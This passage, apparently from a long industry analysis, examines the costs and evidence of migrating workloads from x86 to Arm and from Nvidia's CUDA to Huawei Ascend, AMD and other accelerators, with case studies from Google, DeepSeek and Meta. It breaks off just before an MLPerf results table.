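About half of that claimed advantage came from the lower price. A Graviton2 machine with four virtual processors and 16 gigabytes of memory cost $0.154 an hour, 20 per cent less than its x86 equivalent at $0.192. To get the full 40 per cent, a customer's program also had to run about 12 per cent faster on Graviton2. A customer whose program ran at the same speed still saved 20 per cent. Amazon set both prices, so it could decide how attractive to make its own chip.

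Amazon was in a much stronger position than Calxeda. It already had the data centres and the customers, it didn't have to pay Intel's profit margin, and it could keep unrented chips busy with its own work. Customers could also see that it was unlikely to run out of money.

Many of them didn't have to port anything. From 2020, users of Amazon's managed database service could move to Graviton2 by choosing a different machine type, because Amazon had already rebuilt and tested the database software. In 2021 it added Arm to Lambda, a service that runs short programs on demand, and charged 20 per cent less for it. Moving a Lambda program written in Python or JavaScript usually meant changing one setting, unless the program included compiled libraries.

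Apple began selling Macs with Arm processors in November 2020, which gave many programmers the home machine that Torvalds had wanted. He used one to release a version of Linux in 2022. Graviton2 was on sale six months before those Macs, so Arm laptops can't have started the move to Arm servers, but they probably sped it up. Torvalds's explanation of why programmers prefer a familiar machine has held up better than his prediction. Microsoft introduced its own Arm server processor, Cobalt, in 2023, and Google followed with Axion in 2024.

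### Chips shipped and programs moved

Estimates of Arm's success vary enormously with what analysts count.

| Year | Arm's share of server processors shipped | Share of server revenue from machines without x86 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 7% (mid-year) | – |
| 2024 | – | 18% (third quarter) |
| 2025 | Just over 10% | 32% (third quarter) |
| 2026 | Over 20% (full-year estimate) | 45% (second quarter) |
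| 2027 | 30% (forecast) | – |

Omdia made the 2022 estimate. The later shipment figures come from TrendForce, as reported by 蘇 (2026) in *NVIDIA Vera CPU助攻！Arm市占2027年看衝3成 挑戰Intel、AMD版圖*. The revenue shares are based on figures from the research firm IDC, in insideHPC's *IDC* (2025) and a later update by Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez (2026). Arm accounts for nearly all of the revenue outside x86, and IBM's mainframes and Power machines account for most of the rest.

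Revenue figures exaggerate the shift to Arm because Nvidia pairs its GPUs with its own Arm processors. A rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs sells for millions of dollars, and IDC counts all of it as Arm server revenue. In the first quarter of 2026, servers without x86 processors brought in $58.7 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Arm servers capture over 45 percent of data center market revenue*. IDC (2026) attributes $53.0 billion of that to AI systems with Arm processors. That leaves less than $6 billion for all other non-x86 servers, while ordinary x86 servers brought in about $29 billion.

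Nvidia's chips also have to be separated out of the shipment figures. ServerNews' *TrendForce* (2026) gives Nvidia about 12 per cent of all server processors in 2026, Amazon 4 per cent and Google 3 per cent. More than half of the Arm server chips are therefore Nvidia's. Arm's share of the remaining processors is at most one in eight. Most of Nvidia's customers wanted its GPUs and got an Arm processor with them, so demand for CUDA has helped to weaken x86's dominance in servers.

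Amazon's figures are better evidence of a deliberate move. According to Arm, Graviton supplied over half of the new CPU capacity at AWS in each of the three years to 2025. Arm also says it has reached about half of the CPU computing at the largest cloud companies (reported in June by Wang, 2026, *Arm says it tops 50% share in hyperscale cloud*), but this is its own figure and covers only those companies' servers. An Arm chip in a cloud company's data centre doesn't show that a customer has moved an old program to it, because the customer may have written a new one for Arm or may be using a managed database. The best evidence about old programs comes from Google.

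### What 38,156 changes at Google consisted of

Google decided to run its own services on both x86 and Arm. *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale* (Christopher, Crossan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 38,156 commits (recorded code changes) from this work. By then Google had ported about 30,000 of its more than 100,000 packages (programs bundled with their data for release).

Engineers began with a few of the largest programs, including the databases Spanner, BigQuery and Bigtable. They met weekly with the teams responsible, who expected an enormous job. Often almost nothing compiled at first, but a few simple repairs to shared libraries fixed many programs at once. An engineer quoted in *At Google, the future is multiarch* (Ranganathan and Dobson, 2025) recalled that most of the difficulty was "configs and boring stuff".

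| Kind of change | Commits | Share of all commits | Made by Google's bulk-editing tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings for building, packaging and automatic testing | 32,204 | 84% | 95% |
| Which tests run on Arm, and with what limits | 1,303 | 3% | 53% |
| The tests themselves | 276 | 0.7% | 3% |
| Code that depends on the platform | 236 | 0.6% | 22% |
| Vector instructions and assembly code | 74 | 0.2% | 1% |
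| Tuning for speed on Arm | 18 | 0.05% | 0% |
| Memory order and threads | 12 | 0.03% | 0% |

Changes to program code, as opposed to tests and settings, made up 1 per cent of the commits and less than 4 per cent of the changed lines. But commits are a poor measure of labour, because enabling Arm for a program took one line that a tool could write thousands of times, while a single vector routine might take a specialist weeks. The table is therefore a much better guide to the kinds of problem Google met than to the work they required.

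Google couldn't arrange meetings about 100,000 packages, so it automated the rest of the migration. A tool called Rosie generated small changes in bulk, sent them to the code's owners for review and merged them once the tests passed. Another, CHAMP, started the Arm version of a program on a few machines and compared its crashes and errors with those of the x86 version. If the Arm version did worse, CHAMP took the program off Arm, reported a bug and tried again 30 days later. In one large group of programs, these tools raised the share cleared for Arm from 4.8 to 59.6 per cent, and in the final phase fewer than 0.8 per cent had to return to x86.

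The owners also had to agree to the changes. About 5 per cent refused during the first 300 packages and 0.6 per cent during the next 600 or so. After that, Google approved the changes centrally.

For repairs that needed some judgement, the team built an AI agent named CogniPort. It tries to build a program, reads any error message, edits the code and tries again, then does the same with failing tests. To test the agent, Christopher and colleagues undid 245 repairs that people had made and let it attempt them, and it succeeded on 30 per cent. Ranganathan and Dobson reported in an update that newer Gemini models had raised this to 73.5 per cent by December 2026. A repair counts as a success if the program builds and the tests pass, so the score may include some wrong repairs that no test caught.

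The same update puts the total at roughly 60,000 packages, which account for about 75 per cent of Google's server CPU cycles. These packages can run on Arm, but on any given day many still run on x86. Google always planned to be able to use either, not to get rid of x86.

People still had to write fast vector code, redesign programs that were slow on Arm, and track down obscure faults, such as a bug in the Arm compiler and a hash function that behaved differently on the two processors. They also built the automation and installed the machines.

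Few companies could copy this cheaply. Google keeps nearly all its code in one place, can rebuild everything from source and had years of automated tests. Uber had to rework systems it had built for a single kind of processor before it could run even one simple service on Arm. As it moved on to thousands of services, its engineers ran into problems that had stayed hidden for years, according to Uber's *Adopting Arm at Scale*.

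### Why CUDA is harder to leave, except for a few companies

Google's tools had the most trouble with fast vector code and tuning for a particular chip, and AI kernels consist almost entirely of such work. Christopher and colleagues say that building, reading the error and trying again isn't enough for complex kernels. A database that runs 10 per cent slower on Arm may still be cheaper to run there, but a badly tuned GPU kernel can lose most of the chip's speed, which cancels out any discount on the chip.

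| | From x86 to Arm | From CUDA to another accelerator | Effect on leaving CUDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the code | Recompiles | PyTorch code moves easily, tuned kernels don't | Slower |
| Main libraries | Mostly open source | Nvidia ships cuBLAS and cuDNN as compiled code | Slower |
| Choice of chip after the move | Many makers share one instruction set | Each maker has its own software | Slower |
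| Where the computing goes | Thousands of different programs | Often a few large models | Faster |
| Possible saving | Amazon charged 20% less | Nvidia's gross margin is about 75% | Faster |

Ownership may matter even more than tuning. Arm is proprietary, like CUDA, but its owner licenses it to competing companies. Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and Ampere all make Arm server processors. A company that ports its program to Amazon's Graviton can run it on Microsoft's Cobalt or Google's Axion with little extra work, so it gains a choice of suppliers. By contrast, a company that has written kernels for Amazon's Trainium has to rewrite them to use Google's TPUs.

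This could become less true of Arm. In March 2026 the company announced a processor of its own for the first time, which puts it in competition with its licensees, and it could also raise their fees. Its customers' programs would still run on any of the existing Arm chips, though, and CUDA users can't expect a similar choice if Nvidia raises its prices.

Buyer size differs little between the two markets. The four largest cloud companies already buy about half of all x86 server processors, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Data center CPU dominance is shifting to AMD and Arm*, and hyperscalers account for a similar share of Nvidia's data-centre sales. The software differs more. Google's 50 biggest computing users account for only about 60 per cent of the total, and the rest is spread over a very large number of small programs. An AI company may spend most of its budget on a few models,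 so a team that ports a few dozen kernels can move a large part of that spending to other chips at once. It doesn't need to wait for Apple to sell a suitable laptop or for thousands of other developers to follow.

Leaving CUDA can also save more than moving to Arm. Nvidia's margin is high enough that a rival whose chip costs the same to make could charge half as much and still keep half of its own price as gross profit. AI companies replace their models often, so they can leave old kernels behind and write the next model's kernels for another chip, whereas Google still runs code that is many years old. But frequent replacement leaves less time to recover the cost of porting each kernel.

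The largest AI companies can therefore leave CUDA faster than server customers left x86, but everyone else who depends on custom kernels will probably take longer. A medium-sized company that moved to Arm in 2022 could use compilers, databases and libraries that much larger companies had already fixed, whichever Arm chip it chose. If the same company moves to Trainium, Google's work on TPU kernels will help it very little.

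## From 2022: export controls push Chinese developers off CUDA

Google, Amazon and the American national laboratories all had something to gain from leaving CUDA, so their success is weak evidence about companies that would rather stay. Chinese AI developers are a better test because the American and Chinese governments took away much of their choice.

In October 2022 the United States stopped Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China without a licence. At first this did little to reduce reliance on CUDA, because Nvidia designed slower chips that stayed within the limits and ran the same software. The United States banned one of these, the H800, a year later, and many Chinese companies then relied on another, the H20, according to domain-b's *DeepSeek V4 puts Huawei Ascend 950PR at center of China’s AI race*. In 2025 the United States restricted the H20 too, then eased the restriction.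 By that September, Chinese regulators were telling large technology companies not to buy some of the Nvidia chips they could still legally import.

### Huawei's Ascend chips and CANN

The main domestic alternative is Huawei's Ascend series, whose equivalent of CUDA is CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks). CANN and CUDA have similar parts, but their kernels look quite different.

| | Nvidia | Huawei |
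|---|---|---|
| Kernel language | CUDA C++ | Ascend C |
| Library for moving data between chips | NCCL | HCCL |
| Device name in PyTorch | `"cuda"` | `"npu"` |
| What a kernel mainly describes | The work of one thread | Moving tiles of data between specialised units |

An Ascend chip has cube units, which multiply small matrices, vector units, which apply one operation to many numbers at once, and scalar units, which handle control. The Ascend 950PR that Shan and Patel (2026) tested in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* has 28 cube cores, with two vector cores for each. On an Nvidia GPU, one block of threads can multiply two matrices and take a softmax of the result. On an Ascend chip, the cube cores do the multiplication and the vector cores do the softmax, so the programmer has to pass each tile of data from one to the other and keep both kinds of core busy. A tool like hipify, which mostly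 replaces names, can't reorganise a kernel to divide the work this way.

Developers who only use PyTorch notice the switch much less. BestHub, a site for developers, lists three edits: importing Huawei's back end, changing the device name and choosing an optimiser tuned for Ascend. Huawei's software can also redirect a script's CUDA calls automatically. As with Google's TPUs, model code is easier to move than tuned kernels.

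Huawei has made its chips somewhat easier for CUDA programmers to use. The Ascend 950 generation, which arrived in 2026, can also run code written for individual threads, as CUDA code is. In August 2025 Huawei announced that it would open CANN's source code, and it did so by the end of the year. Before that, developers who hit a fault inside CANN often had to wait for Huawei's engineers to fix it. Huawei makes its money from hardware and had far fewer outside developers than Nvidia, so it had little to lose by letting other people repair its software.

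### Moore Threads copies the interface

Moore Threads, a Beijing company whose founder used to run Nvidia's business in China, imitates CUDA. According to Yicai's *Hard-Tech AI Leaders Post Earnings Beat* (2026), its MUSA system offers "deep compatibility" with CUDA in hardware and software to make migration cheaper. The company's Musify tool converts CUDA source code, much as AMD's hipify does. Another Chinese chip maker, Hygon, bases its software on AMD's ROCm.

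This spares customers a redesign of their kernels, but Moore Threads has to keep up with changes to Nvidia's interface. It also has to worry about the ban on translation in Nvidia's licence, which it said in 2024 didn't apply to Musify. Huawei avoids both problems with its own design, but its customers have more work to do.

### DeepSeek fails to train on Ascend

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had encouraged it to use Huawei's Ascend chips for its next model. Huawei sent a team of engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a successful training run, so it went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Ascend for inference. The newspaper's sources blamed unstable chips, slow connections between them and inferior software.

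Only the last of these three faults relates to CUDA. The Ascend chips of the time also lacked hardware support for FP8, the eight-bit number format in which DeepSeek trains its models, and software could not have added it.

### V4 runs on Huawei's chips from the first day

DeepSeek released a preview of its next main model, V4, on 24 April 2026. The larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. Within hours, Huawei announced support for V4 on its newest chips, Chow and Chen reported in the South China Morning Post. Cambricon, Hygon and Moore Threads also supported the model that day, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Ascend, Cambricon and Hygon Completed Day 0 Adaptation to DeepSeek-V4* (2026). eHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026) reports that a Beijing research institute got the smaller version, V4-Flash, running on more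 than eight kinds of chip.

These announcements show that the models can run on non-Nvidia chips, but little else. DeepSeek warned that V4's capacity might be limited until Huawei shipped its large Ascend 950 systems in the second half of the year, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek Drops Cheaper V4 AI as Huawei Jumps In*. SemiAnalysis found that the serving programs vLLM and SGLang both ran the larger model on Nvidia's chips as soon as it came out.

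It is less clear which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. Reuters reported some training on Huawei's Ascend chips, but Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, notes that "training" could mean several things. Pre-training, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens, takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Much of the later training consists of generating answers and scoring them, which places demands on a chip similar to those of inference. Cunningham finds no evidence that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Huawei's chips, and thinks the company still reserves Nvidia chips for its most important training runs.

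DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) contains further signs that CUDA came first. V4 sends each token to a few specialised sub-networks, called experts, which sit on different chips. DeepSeek wrote a kernel that calculates for one group of experts while moving data for the next, which made typical inference 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast. It tested the method on both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips but published only the CUDA version. It also checked its newer kernels against handwritten CUDA ones, and could make the results match to the last bit.

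By June, researchers had adjusted all of V4's parameters on a large Ascend system, but only in post-training (*SLAI T-Rex*, 2026). Feng (2026) reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* that Chinese chip makers were doing well at inference but struggling with training.

### TileLang: one kernel language for both

DeepSeek wrote those newer kernels in TileLang, an open-source language that researchers at Peking University created with colleagues at Microsoft. Like Triton, it describes operations on tiles and not on threads. The centre of a matrix multiplication looks like this:

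```
for k in T.Pipelined(64, num_stages=3):
    T.copy(A[row, k * 64], A_tile)
    T.copy(B[k * 64, col], B_tile)
    T.gemm(A_tile, B_tile, C_tile)
```

Each of the 64 steps copies one tile from each input into fast memory, multiplies the two tiles and adds the result to `C_tile`. With `num_stages=3`, the programmer asks the compiler to overlap copying and multiplication in a three-stage pipeline. The programmer also decides which tiles go into fast memory and when, but doesn't assign work to threads. Triton leaves most of those memory decisions to its compiler. Control over fast memory suits Ascend, where moving tiles between memories is a large part of the job. The compiler turns `T.gemm` into instructions for the matrix units on an Nvidia chip, or into work for a cube core on an Ascend chip.

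*TileLang* (Wang et al., 2026) reports that programmers can write many fused attention kernels in under 80 lines of Python, with up to 90 per cent less code than hand-written versions need. Its kernels ran up to five times as fast as Triton's on Nvidia's H100 and up to six times as fast on AMD's GPUs, though typical gains will be smaller. V4 uses TileLang kernels in place of most of the hundreds of small PyTorch operations it would otherwise need.

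On 30 September 2026 DeepSeek published TileLang support for Ascend, along with libraries for calculation and communication. It developed them with Huawei's help and tuned them for a system of 128 Ascend 950 chips, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026). DeepSeek called TileLang's programming model simpler than CUDA's, but two of the releases, for matrix multiplication and for communication between experts, are separate Ascend editions of libraries it first wrote for Nvidia's chips.

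### What Liang Wenfeng told investors

In July 2026 a transcript of a long meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors spread online. Huxiu's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026) printed it with a warning that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it, and that it was produced by speech recognition and AI editing. Bloomberg later reported that DeepSeek had paused a fundraising round and that Liang was frustrated by the leak, which suggests the transcript is broadly genuine.

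*Revisiting Liang Wenfeng's Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point* (2026) gives an English version of Liang's remarks, in which he says that CUDA's moat "is collapsing fast", partly because AI can now write the code that a rival needs. He adds that DeepSeek barely depends on Nvidia's software any more, because it built V3 on TileLang while still using Nvidia's chips. The claim about V3 can't be right as it stands, because DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, before TileLang was public, and its report on V3 describes handwritten PTX, Nvidia's own intermediate code. Liang may have meant V3.2, for which DeepSeek published TileLang kernels in September 2025.

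Two people who build such software think he overrates coding agents. In ifeng's *英伟达护城河告急* (2026), Chris Lattner of Modular calls the excitement greatly exaggerated, because writing code is a much smaller part of the job than optimising it. Xu Bing, who worked at Nvidia until April 2026, says checking the code is the bottleneck and that CUDA has the best tools for it.

Liang says that in a normal market, where DeepSeek could buy Nvidia's chips, Chinese chips would struggle to replace them. Because it can't, "everyone is forced to use domestic chips". Although he has every reason to praise his new supplier, he implies that DeepSeek would probably have stayed with Nvidia.

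### Models trained entirely on Chinese chips

Other companies have completed the kind of training run that DeepSeek failed to complete in 2025. Huawei trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascend chips and used 30 per cent of their theoretical arithmetic speed. Meta reported 38 to 43 per cent for Llama 3 on Nvidia's H100s, but Llama 3 uses all its parameters for every token, which makes high utilisation easier to reach. The gap is fairly small for a much younger software system, though Huawei's result came from its own engineers working on its own chips.

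The delivery company Meituan has gone further. It trained LongCat 2.0, with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Meituan didn't name the chip, but it said that each had less memory than an H800, which rules out Huawei's newer models and leads Cunningham to suspect the older Ascend 910B. LongCat uses about 48 billion parameters per token and learned from about 35 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token, so the run took roughly

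6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10²⁵ operations.

Cunningham estimates the final run lasted about 33 days, assuming Meituan matched Huawei's 30 per cent. Meituan says it never had to go back to an earlier saved version. Its engineers designed the model around the chips' limited memory and divided the work among the chips in six ways. The model performs about as well as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the best models.

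### How much of the difficulty was CUDA?

Cunningham's comparison of Huawei's Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's GB300 helps distinguish hardware weaknesses from software weaknesses. The last two figures come from a model of the systems' expected performance, not from side-by-side tests.

| What is compared | How many times better one GB300 is |
|---|---|
| Memory size and speed | About 2 |
| Arithmetic speed in the same number format | About 5 |
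| Inference | 2.9 to 3.3 |
| Training | 8 to 10 |

If both companies' customers used the same share of their chips' arithmetic speed, the GB300 would be about five times as fast as the Ascend chip at training. The estimated gap is eight to ten times. Software accounts for only part of the remaining factor of 1.6 to 2, which also includes the effects of slower links between chips and time lost to breakdowns. On these figures, an Ascend user with software as good as CUDA would still need at least five times as many chips for training. In inference, where memory speed matters more, the whole gap is only about three to one.

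Supply has been a separate obstacle. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) identified high-bandwidth memory as the main limit on Huawei's output. Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its older 910C chips in 2026, according to a report cited by TrendForce, which also names production capacity as the main bottleneck. DeepSeek's allocation was about 16,000 Ascend 950s, which Liang considered equal to 4,000 Nvidia chips. He expected shortages to last through 2028.

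A Chinese company that announces support for domestic chips pleases its government whether or not it uses them much, so the launch-day announcements for V4 are weaker evidence than production use. On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the program it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on Ascend 950s. In a two-hour sample, requests averaged 98,000 tokens, the first word of a typical answer came after 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens a second, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The first delay would be longer for new text, because DeepSeek had already processed and stored most of the input. Still, these are good speeds for a paid service.

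DeepSeek went from a failed training run to large-scale inference on Ascend in about 16 months. Better software explains only part of this change, because the Ascend 950 supports FP8 and the chips used in the failed attempt did not.

### A rival software base, or a second choice?

Jensen Huang has long warned that shutting Nvidia out of China would push its developers towards a rival system. AI Proem's *Part 2*, an essay on V4, argues that this has begun. CANN still lags behind CUDA, but DeepSeek's work gives Huawei a demanding customer, and the resulting improvements to CANN attract other developers. Chu (2026), in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, makes a similar case in the state-run Global Times. Most inference software was tuned for CUDA, so Ascend users spent a long time adapting it and saw slow returns. Now they can start from DeepSeek's code.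 Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's system by 2027 or 2028.

The opposing view is that Chinese developers have kept choosing Nvidia chips whenever they could get them. They bought the H800 and then the H20, both deliberately weakened. Cunningham believes that DeepSeek and Moonshot, another leading Chinese developer, still save their Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

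Both views fit the evidence, because a company can prefer a supplier and still be able to leave it. In Arthur's model, users who prefer B still choose A once A's lead is large enough. The controls made A unavailable, and B gained adopters, libraries and trained engineers that it would not otherwise have had. If Nvidia's chips became freely available again, many of these companies would probably buy them for training, because they are several times faster. But they would keep their Ascend kernels, so leaving Nvidia a second time would take far less work.

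DeepSeek has prepared for either outcome, since DeepInfer also runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. DeepInfer's licence lets anyone reuse the code, but a company with a very different model would have to rewrite and retune some of the kernels.

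## From 2024: what leaving CUDA costs in measured cases

Chinese developers left Nvidia mostly because they had to. A company that can buy any chip has to decide whether the savings would cover the cost of moving. Since late 2024, engineers and analysts have published some of the numbers needed to make that decision.

### When a move pays for itself

Suppose a company uses H hours of Nvidia GPU time a year and pays p(N) for each hour. A rival chip costs p(A) an hour and does r times as much work in that hour, so the company needs 1/r rival hours to replace one Nvidia hour. Moving costs F once, for porting, tuning and testing, and then m a year to keep the new version working. If the company uses the new chips for T years, the move pays for itself when

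T · [H · (p(N) − p(A)/r) − m] > F.

In an invented example, Nvidia's chip costs $3.00 an hour, the rival costs $2.20 and r is 0.9. Replacing one Nvidia hour then costs $2.20/0.9 = $2.44, which saves 56 cents. If F is $5 million, m is $1 million and T is two years, the company must save $3.5 million a year to break even. That takes about 6.3 million GPU-hours a year, or 720 GPUs in constant use.

| Relative speed r | Saving per Nvidia hour | GPUs needed if F is $5 million | GPUs needed if F is $500,000 |
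|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | $0.80 | 500 | 179 |
| 0.9 | $0.56 | 720 | 257 |
| 0.8 | $0.25 | 1,599 | 571 |
| 0.75 | $0.07 | 5,994 | 2,141 |
| 0.73 or less | None | Never pays | Never pays |

A drop in r from 0.9 to 0.8 more than doubles the number of GPUs needed. Below 0.73, the company loses money on every hour, so a larger volume increases the loss.

Cutting the one-off cost, F, tenfold lowers the threshold at r = 0.9 only from 720 GPUs to 257, because upkeep accounts for $1 million of the $1.25 million that the company must then save each year. The rule also doesn't account for timing, since a company usually has to spend much of F before it finds out what r is.

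### Ten recommendation models at Meta

In October 2026, Meta published the most complete measurement of r so far. Zhang and colleagues trained ten of Meta's recommendation models, which choose the posts and advertisements that people see, on AMD's MI350X and on Nvidia's B200, a chip of the same generation. For each model, both runs used the same number of GPUs and the same batch size (the number of examples processed at once).

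| Model | GPUs | Parameters (approximate) | Training speed on AMD, with Nvidia at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 100 million | 82% |
| B | 8 | 100 billion | 114% |
| C | 64 | 200 billion | 121% |
| D | 64 | 300 billion | 98% |
| E | 64 | 300 billion | 94% |
| F | 128 | 3.6 trillion | 92% |
| G | 64 | 30 billion | 92% |
| H | 64 | 500 billion | 96% |
| I | 80 | 1.9 trillion | 102% |
| J | 24 | 20 billion | 130% |

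The geometric mean of the ten ratios is 101.2 per cent, so on average AMD's chip was about as fast as Nvidia's. But AMD's chip was slower on six of the ten models, and the median is about 97 per cent. Models B, C and J raise the average. The mean counts every model equally, so we can't use it to tell which chip would be faster across all of Meta's training.

Meta says it chooses the MI350X for its lower total cost of ownership, but it gives neither prices nor F. The paper has 58 authors, 46 from Meta and 12 from AMD. If each had worked on the project for a year at a cost of $500,000, F would be $29 million. Meta trains on tens of thousands of MI350Xs. At equal speed and the invented prices above, 20,000 of them in constant use would save Meta about $140 million a year, enough to recover the $29 million in less than three months. A company with 200 GPUs would need more than 20 years to recover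 the same amount.

AMD employs some of the authors, and Meta can earn AMD shares by buying its chips, so both companies have reason to present AMD favorably. Still, Zhang and colleagues openly report where Nvidia does better, and Meta had tuned its software for Nvidia's chips for years before it started on AMD's.

### What the tuning consisted of

Reaching these speeds took tuning as well as translation. AMD's hipify tool got the CUDA code running, and later work on one model that ranks posts raised throughput to 1.5 times that of the direct port. If a tuned model just matched the B200 after a gain of that size, its direct port would have run at two-thirds of the B200's speed, below the 0.73 break-even point under the hypothetical prices. A company that stopped there would have concluded, correctly for its own code, that AMD's chips were a bad buy.

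A 1.26-fold gain on that model came from using AMD's larger memory, 288 gigabytes per GPU compared with 180 on the B200. During training, a model reuses the intermediate results of each prediction to work out how to adjust its parameters. If they don't all fit in memory, the chip discards some and recalculates them later. In a test with a small language model, the MI350X could keep them all and processed 96.4 examples a second, while the B200 processed only 71.5 because it had to recalculate so many.

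More memory also allows larger batches, which keep the arithmetic units busier. Larger batches raised model E from 94 to 110 per cent of the B200's speed, and model F from 92 to 95 per cent. Engineers who copy their settings from an Nvidia machine miss these gains, because they chose those settings to fit Nvidia's smaller memory.

Most of the other gains came from rewriting kernels. A recommendation model stores a row of numbers, called an embedding, for each user, page or product. Its tables can have billions of rows. During training, the model looks up rows and adds corrections to them. When many examples involve one popular item, thousands of threads have to update the same row one at a time. Zhang and colleagues rewrote the update kernel so that each of AMD's 64-thread groups handles a single row, with separate code for the most common row lengths. The table gives times in milliseconds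 for four of the 12 set-ups they tested.

| Set-up | B200 | MI350X before tuning | MI350X after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers, 5 tables, lookups spread evenly | 14.40 | 23.6 | 7.72 |
| The same, with some rows much more popular | 4.61 | 9.92 | 3.97 |
| 16-bit numbers, 3 tables, some rows much more popular | 2.39 | 8.79 | 2.65 |
| 32-bit numbers, 6 tables, some rows much more popular | 2.98 | 8.95 | 3.60 |

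Before tuning, AMD's chip took 1.6 to 3.7 times as long as Nvidia's in these four cases. After tuning, it was faster in two and reasonably close in the others. The hardware didn't change, so the first timings reflected the software and were a very misleading measure of the chip.

Matrix multiplication needed a different approach, because each model uses thousands of matrix shapes and engineers can't time every tile size for every shape. Zhang and colleagues replaced the timing with a formula that estimates how long each candidate would take:

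time = rounds × [first load + steps × max(arithmetic time, memory time) + final store].

The number of rounds is the number of tiles divided by the number of processors, rounded up. The formula takes the larger of the two times because the chip fetches data and calculates simultaneously, so the slower activity determines how long the work takes. The search takes microseconds, and the kernels it picks reach 93 per cent of the speed of those found by exhaustive timing. To use the formula for another chip, engineers mainly need to enter that chip's cache sizes and speeds, which should make the next migration cheaper.

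Meta also used AI agents to repair translations that wouldn't compile and to write substitutes for minor CUDA libraries that had no AMD version. Other agents worked on speed. One profiled an attention kernel that took twice as long on the MI350X as on the B200 and found that threads were waiting to add to the same numbers in memory. It rewrote the kernel to add up locally first, which cut the time from 32 to 14 milliseconds. That made the kernel 15 to 20 per cent faster than on the B200 and the whole training run 25 per cent faster than before. Meta reports that, over dozens of kernels, the agents succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time and development took about a tenth as long as usual. The agents worked from a collection of tuning methods written by human specialists, which a smaller company might not have.

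### Where Nvidia's chip is still ahead

Matrix multiplications took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long on the MI350X as on the B200 in all the models. Part of the difference comes from hardware, because the B200 directly supports a number format called TF32, which AMD's chip has to emulate with three 16-bit multiplications. This explains most of model A's poor result, and it will matter less as Meta moves its models to smaller formats. The rest of the difference comes from software, because Nvidia's cuBLAS library handles irregular matrix shapes better than AMD's newer equivalent.

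After tuning, the kernels that PyTorch's compiler generates for transformers, the design behind language models, were still about 30 per cent slower on AMD's chip. Zhang and colleagues trained language models on more than 2,000 MI350Xs but left the results for a later paper. Recommendation models are an easier test in one respect, because Meta rarely uses more than 128 GPUs for one, while large language models need thousands.

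Shan and colleagues report that most of Meta's orders for AMD's next chip, the MI455X, are for a special version suited to recommendation systems, with half the computing silicon and half the memory stacks. They expect Meta's language-model laboratory to prefer Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Even within one company, successfully migrating one kind of AI may do little to help migrate another.

Power is AMD's other weakness. Meta lets the MI350X use 1,000 watts and limits the B200 to 750 so that it can cool both with air. At these limits the MI350X does about 24 per cent less work per watt than the B200. Nvidia normally sets the B200's limit at 1,000 watts, so Meta's cap may have slowed the B200 down. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, an extra 250 watts costs only 2.5 cents an hour, which supports Meta's view that power is a small part of the total cost. But a company whose data centre can't get more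 electricity can install fewer MI350Xs than B200s, so the difference may matter a lot to it.

Running a second make of GPU also created work that benchmarks don't measure. Meta had to extend its monitoring tools to AMD's chips and learn how they fail. The training-failure rate on the AMD machines has fallen by more than half from its peak but is still slightly higher than on the Nvidia machines. The hardest fault to catch was silent data corruption, in which a chip makes a calculation error and keeps running. Meta now repeats suspicious training steps, compares the results from the GPUs in a machine, and removes the machine if one GPU's result differs from the rest. This catches more than twice as many cases as AMD's own checking tool. This work isn't specific to CUDA, but it still counts toward F and m.

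### Benchmarks from 2024 to 2026

Outsiders got much worse results from AMD's previous generation of chips. Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024) spent five months testing the MI300X for *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1*. The chip should have had a huge advantage over Nvidia's on specifications and cost, but its real performance fell well short of its specifications. Bugs made training nearly impossible without a lot of debugging, according to The Decoder's *AMD's software woes leave Nvidia unchallenged in AI chip market, study finds* (2024).

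AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, took the criticism seriously, and by the following April the same research firm thought AMD had picked up its pace (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025, *AMD 2.0*). Shan and colleagues recall that the research firm originally gave AMD no chance of closing the gap with Nvidia. In July 2026 they gave it a great chance if it could produce its new racks in volume and supply its engineers with enough GPUs.

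Price can be a problem even when a chip is fast enough. SemiAnalysis' *AMD vs NVIDIA Inference Benchmark* found that for rentals of less than six months, Nvidia's chips always gave more performance per dollar than AMD's. Hundreds of specialist clouds offered Nvidia's H100 or H200, and competition kept rents down. Few offered AMD's chips, so customers paid more for them than the hardware's cost would suggest. In the break-even rule, having few AMD users raises p(A) for everyone who rents.

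MLPerf, a set of tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons, allows a more direct comparison. Its training tests measure how many minutes a system takes to train a model to a fixed accuracy. The June 2026 round included Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model, and Wccftech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Sweeps MLPerf 6.0 Benchmark, No Competition In Sight* lists these times for systems with eight GPUs:

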